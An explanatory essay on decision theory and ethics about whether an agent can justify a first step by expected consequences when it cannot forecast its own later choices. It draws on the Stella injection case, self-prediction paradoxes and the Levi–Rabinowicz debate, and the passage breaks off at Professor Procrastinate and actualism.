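# Justifying an action by its consequences when the agent cannot forecast its own later behaviour

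## Why do an agent's own later choices matter to justifying what it does now?

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong because of how its results compare with those of the other available acts. Its best-known version is utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who measured results by pleasure and pain. Most other moral theories also give results some weight, so difficulty in knowing results is a problem for them too.

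Results seldom come from a single act. The value of enrolling on a course, borrowing money or starting a treatment depends on whether the same person later studies, repays the loan or finishes the treatment. Anyone who wants to justify the first step by its results therefore needs some view about the later steps, even though these are free choices the person hasn't made yet.

### Actual results and expected results

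Consequentialists disagree about whether to judge an act by the results it would actually have or by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the difference with Alice, who buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Judged by actual results, Alice acted wrongly, though some consequentialists add that she did so blamelessly. She acted rightly if expected value is the standard, because the ticket was very likely to help given what she knew.

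The probabilities in the sum are usually the agent's credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Greaves defines one act as objectively better than another when its consequences are better, and subjectively better when its expected value is higher by the agent's credences at the time of decision. She notes that one could instead use the probabilities that the agent's evidence supports. These differ from the agent's credences when the agent thinks better of itself than the evidence supports, as people often do about their own future conduct.

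What follows relies mostly on expected value, because someone who has to choose now wants a justification at the time of choosing. Actual results can't provide one when nobody can work them out in advance, though they can still determine which act is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball even though golfers need not calculate the forces.

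### Stella's two injections

*Probabilism* (Cohen and Timmerman, 2023) uses a small medical case. Stella's job is to give a patient, Bob, two injections, one after the other. Giving both cures him, which is worth +10. Giving only the first harms him, which is worth -10. Giving neither leaves him ill but does him no new harm, which is worth 0. Each of these options is an act-set, meaning one act or a series of acts assessed together.

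In the original version Stella would freely omit the second injection if she gave the first. The case then has the same structure as the older story of Professor Procrastinate, who would agree to review a student's paper and then not review it. Here it is more useful to leave the matter uncertain. Let p be the probability that Stella gives the second injection if she gives the first. The expected value of starting is

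10p - 10(1 - p) = 20p - 10.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so starting is better only when p is above 0.5. Starting is worth +8 at p = 0.9 and -6 at p = 0.2. Suppose Stella feels 90 per cent sure of herself, although her record supports only 20 per cent. She should start if we use her own credence for p, but leave Bob alone if we use the probability her evidence supports.

The same reasoning works for any case with this shape. Call the value of the best result b, the value of the worst w, and the value of the safe alternative s, with s somewhere between them. Starting has the higher expected value when pb + (1 - p)w is greater than s. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

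p* = (s - w) / (b - w).

The numerator is what the agent stands to lose by starting and failing to finish, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst results. Two of Cohen and Timmerman's variations show how much p* can change while Stella stays the same person.

| Case | Both injections (b) | First only (w) | Neither (s) | Break-even p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | +10 | -10 | 0 | 0.5 |
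| The first injection alone kills Bob | +10 | -10,000 | 0 | about 0.999 |
| The first alone kills Bob, and without a cure his illness kills him tomorrow | +10 | -10,000 | -9,999 | about 0.0001 |

Cohen and Timmerman set the chance of a second injection at 10 per cent in both of the lethal cases, which makes starting worth -8,999 in each. Doing nothing is worth 0 in one case, which is far better than starting, and -9,999 in the other, which is clearly worse. So Stella should do nothing in the first case and start in the second, although her doubt about herself is the same in both. Neither verdict requires a precise value of p. A rough idea of which side of the break-even point p* it falls on is enough, and when p* is close to 0 or 1, even a very rough idea is often enough. Ignorance of one's own later choices matters most when p* lies in the middle of the range within which one can't narrow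 p down.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. An act-set lists what Stella does along one course of events, while her policy would also cover what she'd do if Bob came out in a rash after the first injection, or if a colleague called her away. Someone who knew her policy and how likely each situation was could calculate p. The term is standard in work on AI systems, where a learned policy is one that training has produced.

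### Four reasons why p may be missing

Sometimes the agent is too complex to model. Whether Stella finishes Bob's treatment may depend on her sleep, workload, temperament and many details of her memory. Even if determinism is true and there is a definite answer to what she would do, we may be unable to compute it. This is ordinary ignorance, and we can reduce it by looking at her track record. If she has begun forty such treatments and finished thirty, 0.75 is a decent first estimate of the probability that she will finish this one, and we can reach it without understanding her. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that Bob's treatment resembles the previous forty.

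But if Stella's later act is not yet settled, everything true about the present leaves both choices open, and even a better model could not show which one she will make. Cohen and Timmerman think that free acts are unsettled in this way but can still have objective probabilities, and the expected-value sum requires only a probability. Philosophers who deny that free acts have objective probabilities would need another source for p.

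Or Stella may still be deciding whether to give the second injection, in which case asking for p is asking for the outcome of her deliberation before she has finished it. The North American Anglican's essay *Secular Stories Part 3* reports that the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre identified four systematic sources of unpredictability in human affairs, one of which is each agent's inability to predict some of its own future actions. Another is conceptual innovation. Nobody could have predicted the wheel, for example, because predicting it would have meant inventing it. Deliberation seems similar, because if Stella forecasts her decision by working through all the reasons for and against the injection, she has come very close to deciding. More data about Stella wouldn't obviously help her make the forecast, although it might help someone watching her.

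A forecast can also become inaccurate because the agent reacts to it. If Stella hears that p is 0.2, she may set an alarm and finish the treatment, but if she hears that it is 0.95, she may stop taking care. There may be no figure that stays accurate after she hears it. For example, if she finishes whenever she hears a figure below 0.5 and stops whenever she hears 0.5 or more, every figure she is told will be wrong. A colleague can avoid this problem by keeping the forecast private.

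Complexity and unsettledness make the agent's later behaviour hard for anyone to forecast, whereas deliberation and reaction mainly create difficulties for the agent itself, or for whoever must tell the agent the forecast. A real case may well involve several of these at once.

Often the result is a range for p rather than a single number. If Stella can say only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the expected value of starting lies between -4 and +6, which doesn't settle whether she should start. Greaves considers rules for agents who hold a set of probabilities like this. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative does better on every probability in the set, so Stella may either start or refrain. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative does better on any probability in the set, so it permits Stella neither to start nor to refrain. The liberal rule is more workable,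 but it justifies starting only weakly, since it supports refraining just as well.

### How this differs from ignorance of the distant future

A much broader objection is that nobody knows the long-run results of anything. James Lenman influentially stated this objection in 2000. According to the summary of his argument in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), many important acts, and a very large number of seemingly trivial acts further back in the causal chain, affect which people will later exist. On this argument, the consequences of such acts are massive and impossible to trace, and only a tiny fraction of them are foreseeable. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, gives the example of a doctor who saved a pregnant woman centuries ago and thereby saved an ancestor of Hitler.

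Greaves accepts much of this. If she stops to help an old lady across the road, she delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child a couple conceives. She therefore rejects the hope of some philosophers that an act's effects die away over time. She also rejects the hope that the good and bad effects cancel. If each effect adds or subtracts a fixed amount at random, as in a random walk, the expected size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects, so a hundred times as many effects make it about ten times larger. She concludes that nobody can justifiably be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better actual results than another.

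Expected value can still guide a choice whose distant consequences are unforeseeable, at least in simple cases. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. If we give the two stories equal credence, they cancel out, and we can choose by the visible benefit. Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, made the same point earlier with an example about a dictator's prisoners. You choose whether Smith lives, and a coin toss you never see determines whether Jones gets the same fate or the opposite one. Choosing life for Smith saves one and a half lives on average, and choosing death saves half a life. With a third prisoner, Wilson, whose fate depends on a separate coin toss, the averages are two and one. Norcross thinks the choice stays just as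 clear with seven million other prisoners.

Greaves doesn't think this covers every case. Saving children from malaria probably affects population size in a systematic way, and there are serious arguments that this effect is good and serious arguments that it is bad, which can't be neatly paired so that they cancel. She calls such cases complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, is more hopeful and argues on statistical grounds that we can know that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences.

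Stella's problem would remain even if someone answered Lenman completely. The reply from symmetry does not help her, because Bob can end up half-treated only if she starts, so there is no matching possibility if she does nothing. Dividing her credence equally among the possibilities does not help either, because the answer depends on how she divides up the alternatives, and nothing singles out one division as correct. If the alternatives are "finishes" and "does not finish", p is 0.5 and starting is worth 0. If they are "finishes", "forgets" and "refuses", p is one third and starting is worth about -3.3. Greaves discusses the same problem using the colours of books on a shelf.

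The larger difference is that Stella can *decide* about the second injection. If the link between Smith's fate and Jones's in Norcross's case were a choice you will make tomorrow instead of a coin toss, it would be strange simply to give Jones a 50 per cent chance, because you could resolve to save him. Norcross advises agents who feel overwhelmed by the unknown to focus on what is within their control. That is good advice about coins and distant dictators, but it settles much less when the unknown is one's own later choice, which is within one's control in one sense and, until the time comes, outside it in another.

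Mason (2015), in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, holds that a moral theory must define right action so that agents could reasonably count as responsible for acting rightly or wrongly. She thinks this may exclude consequences that they can't know about or control. Stella can hardly exclude the missing second injection on those grounds, since she would be the one who failed to give it. But Mason also discusses a person who can save a life only by beating the chess champion Karpov. The person can physically make each of the winning moves but doesn't know how to win, so being able to perform every step in a series is a weak kind of ability. Stella does know how to give injections, but she may have no way of making sure now that she will give the second one. A firm intention might raise p a great deal without raising it to 1.

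Refusing to count results that depend on a later voluntary act is a poor way to avoid the whole problem, because it excludes too much when applied to one's own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an undeveloped position of roughly this kind, on which a person who gives a friend steak knives does not cause the killing the friend later commits with them. On such a view, Stella could no longer cite Bob's cure as her reason for starting, because the cure depends on a later voluntary act just as his abandonment does.

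She therefore has to take some view of p, although p is partly a fact about her to estimate and partly something for her to decide. The question is whether an agent in her position can justify the first step by its expected results when the agent's later choices are too complex to model, not yet settled, still under deliberation, or sensitive to the forecast itself. A further question is what, if anything, could replace the missing probability.

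## Can an agent predict its own choices?

Philosophers have given two separate arguments that an agent can't predict its own choices, or at least not always. The first is logical. If an agent is disposed to do the opposite of any forecast it hears, then no forecast it hears can be true. The second holds that while someone is deciding between options, she can't have an option-credence, meaning a credence about which of those options she will choose. Stella needs a probability that she will give Bob the second injection before she can justify the first by its expected value, so either argument would be a problem for her if it applied to her case.

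### The agent that defies its forecast

The essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99 per cent accuracy. One test subject is a rebel. If he hears that he will do something with a probability of 50 per cent or more, he doesn't do it, and if he hears a lower figure, he does. The machine is just as accurate about him as long as he hasn't seen its forecast. The researchers then use it to forecast what he will do once they show him that forecast, and he will try to make the forecast wrong whatever it is.

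The argument rests on three assumptions:

- Prediction: some process f always gives an accurate forecast of the outcome of any process.
- Rebellion: some process g, when it receives a forecast of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: g can run with f inside it, so that g receives f's forecast about g.

By Rebellion, g turns right if f forecasts that it will turn left, and left if f forecasts that it will turn right. Either way the forecast is false, which contradicts Prediction, so the three assumptions can't all be true. This holds even if f has all the information about g and g uses no randomness.

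The neuroscientist Donald MacKay raised a related difficulty in 1960. Suppose a scientist knows the complete state of Stella's brain and writes down what she will do at noon. If Stella reads the forecast and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist described. The scientist could write another forecast that allows for her believing it, but it would be correct only if she did believe it. MacKay therefore thought she would not be mistaken to reject it.

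The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that hiding a forecast from a rebel isn't enough to stop him from defying it, because a rebel with the predictor's data and computing power could work out the forecast himself. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that Scriven had overlooked time. The predictor and the rebel each have to work through the other's calculation. Either can finish if given enough time, but they can't both have enough time in the same contest. Scriven therefore hadn't described a rebel whose choice no predictor could forecast.

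A system can make predictions about itself false without having a mind. Jenann Ismael calls such systems counterpredictive devices. A lamp would be one if someone wired it to a forecasting computer so that the forecast "on" switched it off and the forecast "off" switched it on. The lamp is deterministic, but the computer can't announce its state correctly. The argument places a limit on any predictor whose forecasts affect what it is forecasting, so it isn't evidence of free will.

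The same reasoning has an exact form in computing. The halting problem is to write a program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop. If someone had written one, a second program could run it on the second program's own code, then loop for ever if the answer is "stops" and stop if the answer is "loops for ever". Either answer would be wrong, so nobody can write the first program. The same argument applies to a chooser that consults a predictor of its own choice, then turns right if the prediction is "left" and left if the prediction is "right". The predictor can't solve this by simulating the chooser step by step, because the simulated chooser will also consult the predictor, which starts another simulation inside the first, and no forecast is ever produced.

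Of the three assumptions, Prediction is the one we have to give up for programs, because if the predictor is computable, then so is a program that uses it as a subroutine and does the opposite. With the grandfather paradox, people usually conclude instead that the time traveller can't kill his grandfather, which amounts to giving up Rebellion. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* suggests that giving up Rebellion might also be reasonable for some self-predictions. If the rebel can't help forming an accurate forecast between intending to act and acting, he will never manage to defy it. Giving up Rebellion is much less plausible when the forecast comes from somebody else, and the essay's position there is that we can't always predict what such an agent will do.

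That conclusion is correct but narrow. It rules out only a predictor that is right about every agent in every situation, including those where the agent uses the forecast as a reason to do something else. Few people who leave things unfinished do so to prove a forecaster wrong. Stella is more likely to react mildly, for example by setting an alarm when she hears a discouraging figure, and a forecaster can allow for that.

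### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast based on election polls can be true even though people react to it, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed the same for economic forecasts. Let r(q) be the probability that Stella gives the second injection after hearing a forecast of q. The forecast is accurate when r(q) = q, which means that q is a fixed point of r.

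Suppose r is continuous, so a small change in the forecast never makes her behaviour jump. Since r(0) and r(1) are probabilities, r(0) is at least 0 and r(1) is at most 1. The graph of r against q therefore starts on or above the diagonal r(q) = q and ends on or below it. Because the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal at some value of q, and a forecast of that value is accurate.

For example, suppose discouraging forecasts make her more careful, so that if she hears that her probability of finishing is q, she finishes with probability r(q) = 0.9 - 0.6q. She then finishes with probability 0.9 if she hears 0, and 0.3 if she hears 1. The forecast is accurate when r(q) = q, which gives 1.6q = 0.9, so q = 0.5625. A colleague can therefore tell her accurately that she has about a 56 per cent chance of finishing. No forecast is accurate for the rebel, because his r drops from 1 to 0 at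 q = 0.5 and never equals q.

Continuity is more plausible for a crowd than for one person. Each voter may switch sides abruptly on hearing some particular poll figure, but different voters switch at different figures, so the total moves smoothly. If Stella is deterministic, for any given forecast she either finishes or doesn't, so her r takes only the values 0 and 1 and can't be continuous unless the forecast makes no difference to whether she finishes. A colleague's credence can still vary smoothly. Suppose he knows that she finishes whenever the figure she hears is below some threshold, and he thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After telling her q, his credence that she will finish is 1 - q, so he can announce 0.5 and go on believing it. This is weaker accuracy than the researchers wanted from their machine, since it means only that about half of such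 people would finish, but it is enough for an expected-value calculation.

There may also be several fixed points. Suppose that high forecasts encourage Stella and low ones dishearten her, and that r(q) = 3q² - 2q³. Then forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all accurate if announced. Telling her that she will certainly finish makes it true, and so does telling her that she certainly won't. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either of these two forecasts, but one who cares about Bob does.

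A fixed point may also exist without anyone finding it. Suppose a colleague doesn't know r. He announces a figure, sees how often Stella finishes over many treatments, and announces that frequency next time. With r(q) = 0.9 - 0.6q this works, and his figures settle near 0.56. Now suppose she reacts more sharply, so that r(q) = 1.5 - 2q, cut off at 0 and 1. The fixed point is 0.5, but even if he starts very close to it, at 0.45, his corrections take him away from it. His next figures are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, and after that they alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

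Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and colleagues found a similar result for artificial learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). In reinforcement learning, a system tries out acts and shifts towards those that have brought high rewards. In a Newcomb-like setting, the rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as on its act, for instance because something in the environment predicts what the learner will do. The learners they studied, which choose by estimating the value of each act, can settle only on a policy whose acts are all best *given that the learner has that policy*. Such a policy always exists in the settings they considered, but in some of them the learner normally can't converge to it, and so never settles on any policy.

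### Betting on one's own choice

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi developed the argument that deliberating about a choice interferes with predicting it, even if the agent has no wish to defy a forecast and nobody announces one. Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions. On the weak thesis, someone who is choosing between options doesn't give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, she doesn't give them any probabilities at all.

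The argument for the strong thesis starts from betting. Someone who thinks a horse has a 45 per cent chance of winning should be willing to pay up to 90 for a ticket that returns 200 if the horse wins, and to sell it at the same price. The ratio of the price to the prize is her betting rate, and many theorists identify it with her credence.

Suppose Stella is choosing between two evening courses. Course A is worth 100 to her and course B is worth 90. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 20 if she chooses B. If she buys it for a price c and takes B, she gets 90 + 20 - c, which is more than 100 as long as c is below 10. She will therefore pay up to 10 for a prize of 20, which is a betting rate of 0.5. This rate does not mean she thinks there is an even chance that she will choose B, because she will certainly choose A without the ticket and B if she buys it for less than 10.

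The rate also changes when the prize does.

| Prize if she chooses B | Most she will pay | Implied credence in B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | about 0.17 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 |

In every row, the most she will pay is the prize minus 10. That maximum reflects how much money it takes to get her to choose B instead of A, not how likely she was to choose B anyway. Spohn argues, in Rabinowicz's reconstruction, that this holds for any bet on one's own present act. The bet's appeal depends on the net gain and never on the odds, so there is no betting rate and hence no credence.

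Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers an agent who prefers act A to act B and can bet on her own choice. If a ticket pays 20 when she chooses A, she can buy it for 20 and be no worse off than if she had chosen A without it, so her betting rate for A is 1. If that is also her credence, she is certain that she will choose A. On Levi's version of the weak thesis, an act that she is certain she won't perform isn't available to her, so A, the best option, is the only one left. Principles of rational choice could then no longer serve their purpose of separating acceptable options from unacceptable ones. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should use credences about her own options to calculate expected values.

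Rabinowicz doesn't think Levi has shown that her betting rate for A is 1. She is willing to buy the ticket *and* choose A, but it doesn't follow that she is willing to buy the ticket. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, yet unwilling to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, giving both of Stella's injections is a good idea, but giving the first may not be. Levi replies that in his scenario buying the ticket and choosing A is by assumption a single option under her control, so there is no doubt about whether she will carry it out. To consider the ticket separately, he says, we would have to put her in a situation where she isn't deciding between A and B, and he accepts that she can have credences in that situation.

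Levi seems to be right about the scenario he describes. But Rabinowicz has a better objection, which is to accept that betting rates fail here but deny that credences do too. A bet is a poor measure of a belief when offering the bet changes the belief. For example, if a stranger is keen to bet you that a horse will lose, you may well suspect inside information and lower your estimate of the horse's chances, but you still had an estimate before the offer. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, likewise blames a flawed model of how to measure belief.

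Rabinowicz proposes a way to measure Stella's credence, in principle, without bribing her. She promises to trade a ticket on B at a stated price, with no idea whether she will have to buy or sell it. Suppose the prize is 20 and her credence in B is 0.1. At a price of 2, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0, so she can accept. At a price of 5 she expects to lose 3 if she has to buy, and at a price of 1 she expects to lose 1 if she has to sell. If she judges the promise by the worse of its two expected values, 2 is the only price she will accept, and dividing it by the prize gives her credence of 0.1. Rabinowicz admits that this is hardly a practical method, because if she suspects that she will be the buyer, she has a new reason to choose B. Under Levi's own rule for choice under uncertainty, she would also have to refuse. Still, the example suggests that a credence about one's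 present options can have some connection with betting even though the ordinary connection fails.

In his 2007 reply, Levi explains that he always meant the argument to depend on equating credences with betting rates. He thinks credences about one's own options are useless if they aren't equated with betting rates, but he doesn't claim they are incoherent.

### Are option-credences any use?

Spohn had made the same complaint more simply. A decision-maker chooses the act she likes best, however likely or unlikely she is to choose it. The expected value of starting Bob's treatment depends on how likely each result is *if* Stella starts, not on how likely she is to start. Spohn therefore saw no reason to suppose that she has any credence about whether she will start.

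Rabinowicz answers that a credence doesn't disappear just because it is useless. Suppose that on Monday Stella has good evidence about what she will choose on Friday. When she begins to deliberate on Friday, she still has the evidence and remembers what she concluded from it. Beginning to deliberate gives her no reason to abandon that conclusion. Rabinowicz also suggests that the credence may save her time, since an unattractive option that she is very unlikely to choose may not deserve much thought.

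His other example is Death in Damascus. A man is trying to avoid Death, who is waiting in one of two cities and is good at predicting where people go. As the man inclines towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, which gives him a reason to prefer the other, until he inclines towards that one and the same thing happens. It helps to describe this by saying that his credence about his own choice changes as he deliberates. Spohn replied to Rabinowicz that this treats decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate, for which he thinks it quite inadequate. That may be a fair point about decision theory, but it doesn't show that the man has no credence about his choice.

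Joyce agrees with Spohn that option-credences never *justify* an act. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes him as saying that it is always fallacious to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". But Joyce thinks we need these beliefs to explain how deliberation leads to action. On his account, a person's confidence that she will decide on A rises as A comes to look better than the alternatives, and she has normally decided once she is certain. This would be wishful thinking about most subjects, but beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, so becoming more confident supplies the evidence for being more confident. Stella's encouraging forecasts worked in much the same way, although they came from a colleague.

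"Always" may be too strong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* points out that if the rebel enjoys proving forecasts wrong, including his own, then expecting himself to do one thing gives him a good reason to do another. But the reason comes from his enjoyment, so someone who doesn't enjoy this wouldn't have it.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the thesis. He argues that if people lost their option-credences every time they deliberated, gaps in credence would be commonplace, and that such gaps cause trouble for conditional probability, the usual rule for revising credences on new evidence, and decision theory. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote several of his examples to answer them, and some are hard to dismiss. In one, Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to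 Iraq. If he can't have a credence about going to Iraq, he can't have one about whether his wife will be worried. It also seems odd that onlookers may forecast his choice when he may not, since he usually has better evidence about himself than they do.

### Looking through the question

Liu and Price answer that gaps in credence are ordinary, much as a car's navigation system has no current route while it is recalculating. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75 per cent confident, and there isn't yet another figure to report. Deliberating about what to do is also a way of updating one's view of what one will do, so we should expect a similar gap during deliberation.

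This comparison makes the gap look harmless, but it doesn't explain what is special about one's own choices, since Marple could easily keep 75 per cent as a provisional figure. Liu and Price draw their explanation from Richard Moran's work on transparency. If you ask Stella whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window rather than examining her own mind. The question about her belief is transparent because she answers it by answering a question about the weather. If you ask whether she believed *yesterday* that it would rain, she has to consult her memory and treat her past belief as a fact to discover. Moran thinks that "What am I going to do now?" works like the question about today's rain. Stella answers it by considering what is worth doing, and she knows what she will do because she has decided.

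They illustrate this with a guest in a bed and breakfast. The landlady asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. His answer about today is an order she can charge him for, while his answer about tomorrow is only a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts, she sarcastically asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order it today. He can answer the second question only by deciding whether to have toast.

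Liu and Price accept that a man deciding what to have for breakfast may have some estimate of how likely he is to choose each option. He may remember yesterday's forecast, or carry a phone that predicts his breakfasts. They also accept that we could call these estimates credences, or count the man and his phone as one agent, and that the thesis that a deliberating agent has no credences about his own choice would then be false. So they think much of the dispute is about words. They find that Joyce, who presents himself as an opponent of the thesis, accepts what they take to be its substance, which is that a rational agent may legitimately ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do while she is deliberating. Joyce treats the intentions she forms as a kind of belief, whereas Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the measurement of credence by bets, kept intentions and beliefs apart.

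### Difficult resolutions

The toast example is persuasive partly because ordering toast is easy. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks that the difficulty arises only with harder undertakings, such as giving up smoking. She borrows Berislav Marušić's case of someone who is thinking of running a marathon, which takes months of training, and who has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. Believing that she will stick to the training goes against her evidence, but if she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. Vavova thinks that if we simply welcome predictions, as Hájek does, we must either be irrational, be insincere or never decide to do anything difficult.

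She compares this runner with another who will certainly do the training but has only a 30 per cent chance of getting a place through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. The runners should think about their own chances differently, because a runner can control whether she sticks to the training but not whether she wins the lottery. Someone who treats her own perseverance like a lottery draw is mistaken about what she controls, and the mistake may itself cause her to fail.

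But Vavova doesn't want the runner to ignore her record. A long-time smoker who ignores the statistics on quitting may try to stop suddenly, in a stressful month, with nobody to help. He could use the statistics to judge how hard quitting will be and plan for it. Vavova thinks deliberation makes prediction more complicated but not impossible.

Vavova leaves open exactly what the complication is, but sketches two possibilities. In the first, the runner may accept that her objective chance of failure is high and still have a lower credence that she will fail, because statistics don't constrain free agents as external obstacles do. As Vavova notes, this violates the Principal Principle, the rule that credences should match known chances. The second possibility keeps the runner's credence equal to the chance but treats the evidence behind it as weaker when the matter is up to the agent.

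The first sketch would be dangerous for Stella to use. She felt 90 per cent sure of herself when her record supported 20 per cent, and if her freedom entitled her to raise the figure, Bob would suffer for the error. The second is safer because it gives her a wider range around 20 per cent, and whether that range matters depends on the break-even probability. It is a separate question whether she is being evasive by citing such a figure at all.

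### A perfect self-predictor

Suppose the runner's evidence improved until she was certain what she would do. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker argues that she could then no longer deliberate rationally about it, unless her certainty came from having already decided. His argument covers certainty with any other basis, such as a brain scan combined with complete psychological laws, or the word of an infallible oracle.

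A perfectly rational agent who is certain on such a basis that she will do X can't abandon the certainty at will, because people can't choose beliefs of this kind. Being perfectly rational, she also can't decide on something other than X while she remains certain. So she can't decide on anything else, and an alternative to X could come about only by luck. As far as her own powers go, X is inevitable, and she has nothing left to deliberate about. An omniscient agent would have this sort of certainty about everything she did. Baker concludes that nobody could be both omniscient and perfectly rational, which is awkward for philosophers such as Michael Smith, who explain what we have reason to do by what such an agent would do or advise.

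A perfect self-predictor of this kind couldn't do what the rebel does either, because she can't rationally decide against a forecast she is certain of. Rebellion therefore fails in her case.

Perhaps the agent could set her knowledge aside while she decides. Rabinowicz describes a view on which the part of the mind that makes choices doesn't have access to all of her beliefs. Baker objects that ignoring information makes sense only when it is irrelevant or likely to mislead, as when he ignores his students' taste in music while marking their papers. If a theory defines the right choice as the fully informed one, its defenders have no grounds for calling any information irrelevant.

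Baker allows that fallible knowledge leaves room for deliberation. Someone may know from experience that she won't finish a paper without a deadline and still sensibly consider the reasons for finishing it, because this time she might. He is less sure about someone who is *certain* that her chance of doing X is exactly 70 per cent. Stella, by contrast, has only an estimate, based on thirty completed treatments out of forty, and she knows that it could be wrong.

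### Choices that lie ahead

Stella is choosing whether to give the first injection, and wants to know how likely she is to go on to give the second. The logical argument applies to later choices too, since a forecast she hears today can change what she does tomorrow. But it rules out an accurate announced figure only if her probability of finishing jumps as the announced figure varies, so that the two never match. Often a range is all she needs. If her probability of finishing is between 0.3 and 0.9 whatever forecast she hears, she can be told that range and it will still be true. This is enough to justify starting if the break-even probability is below 0.3, or leaving Bob alone if it is above 0.9.

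The thesis about deliberation mainly concerns present choices. Levi holds that an agent can predict her own later choices just as she predicts other people's. Joyce likewise limits the freedom to ignore one's evidence to acts one is currently deliberating about. Ramsey thought that a person could treat her future conduct as a question of fact, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by dissociating herself from her future self. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn seemed in 1978 to consider extending the strong thesis to future acts, but by 1999 he allowed that people can have credences about them. Frederic Schick, however, thinks that one can agonise about a later choice beforehand, and that this is enough to bring it under the weak thesis.

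Rabinowicz uses a small game to show why an agent needs expectations about her own later choices. The player who moves first can stop at once, and then both players get 9. If she continues, the other player can either end the game with 0 for both or hand the move back to her, and she can then choose 0 or 10 for both. Continuing makes sense only if she expects to choose 10 at the end. If she could form no expectation about that choice, she couldn't work out whether to stop or continue.

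Stella is even better placed, because the probability she needs is conditional. The strong thesis forbids only unconditional probabilities of her present options and of anything that depends on them. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.75 probability that she will finish if she starts, and that Bob can't be cured unless she starts and finishes. If she also had a credence of 0.6 that Bob will be cured, her credence in starting would have to be 0.6 / 0.75, or 0.8, which the thesis forbids while she is deciding whether to start. So she can't have a credence that Bob will be cured. But she can keep the 0.75, which is the only probability she needs to calculate the expected value of starting: 20 × 0.75 - 10 = 5.

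An agent cannot avoid the strong thesis by assigning rough probabilities to her present options, because Levi excludes ranges as well as single numbers. He permits both for later choices. The restriction doesn't apply to observers. A colleague can forecast Stella's present choice as well as her later ones, provided he allows for any reaction she has to his forecast. A developer forecasting the behaviour of a trained AI system is in much the same position.

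Stella might still try to settle the matter now by deciding to give both injections. According to Levi, an act is an option for her only if she is certain that she will carry it out if she chooses it. If she could make sure today that both injections happen, she should choose both and would not need p. If she doubts that today's decision will last until the second injection is due, she can choose to give the first with some probability of giving the second, but giving both is not one of her present options.

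## Should an agent's likely later failings count in what it ought to do now?

Even if Stella knew what she would do after giving the first injection, she would still have to work out whether she ought to give it. Like most philosophers in the debate, we can assume that there is a fact about what she would do, though Cohen and Timmerman deny this in *Probabilism*. A statement of what an agent would freely do in certain circumstances is called a counterfactual of freedom. In the original version of Stella's case, p is 0 because she would freely omit the second injection. Yet she is able to give it, and it seems strange that she could escape a duty to cure him by pointing out that she wouldn't bother to finish.

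### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 under the name Holly Goldman. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that the student will soon give as a job talk. There are three possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. She agrees and writes the review, and the student gets a first-rate job.
2. She declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else, and a second-rate job follows.
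3. She agrees but never writes the review, and the student gets no job.

She is able to write a good review, and nobody would stop her. But if she agreed, she wouldn't write it.

Actualists think Procrastinate ought to decline, because the student would get a second-rate job if she declined and no job if she agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) defines actualism as the view that an agent ought to perform an act at a given time if and only if she can perform it and what would happen if she did is better than what would happen if she performed any alternative at that time. Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel independently worked out versions of this view in 1976, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended another in 1986.

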